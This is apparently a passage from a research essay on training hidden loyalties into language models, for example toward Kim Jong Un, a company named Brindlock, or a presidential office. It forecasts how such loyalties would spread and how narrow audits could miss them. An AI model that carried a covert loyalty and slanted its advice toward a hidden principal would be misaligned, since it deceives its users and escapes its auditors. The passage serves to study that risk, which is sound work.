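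It is less clear whether the loyalty would spread to other autocrats. Overlap and readability both imply some spread, since leading a country is probably easy to read from a leader's name, but the record of trained loyalties so far implies little or none. A reasonable guess is that the model would favour other autocrats slightly more in direct comparisons between leaders but would rarely change its advice. The increase should be larger for leaders the model associates with Kim than for national leaders in general. If it were equal for both, the loyalty would be spreading by category, as the toy model predicts for an unfamiliar name.

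The experiments on combining facts imply that the loyalty would apply to Brindlock but barely extend to its founder, Tarrant, or its phones. The toy model implies that dispositions toward a very large number of companies would also change slightly. Both could be true, in which case an auditor who checked only Brindlock's founder and products would conclude that the loyalty was narrow, while one who tested a hundred unrelated companies might not.

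The forecast for Kim is less certain than the table suggests, because much of the training data about his government is critical and would contradict the loyalty. The loyalty could therefore be as brittle as praise for Enron's accounting, and damage to the model's other knowledge could hide any spread to his associates. A popular head of state would avoid much of this problem and be the better choice for a first experiment.

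The principal might also be an office, such as the US presidency, which the essay on hidden goals counts as a possible principal separate from whoever holds it. If the training examples name only a serving president, they don't establish whether the model should serve the person or the office after an election. A model that treats the person as the principal should stay loyal to the former president, while one that treats the office as the principal should transfer its loyalty to a successor who may hold opposite views. Existing associations favour the person, because most of what a model knows about a president is attached to the name. The same question would arise for Brindlock if another company bought it, and the model would have even less prior knowledge to resolve it.
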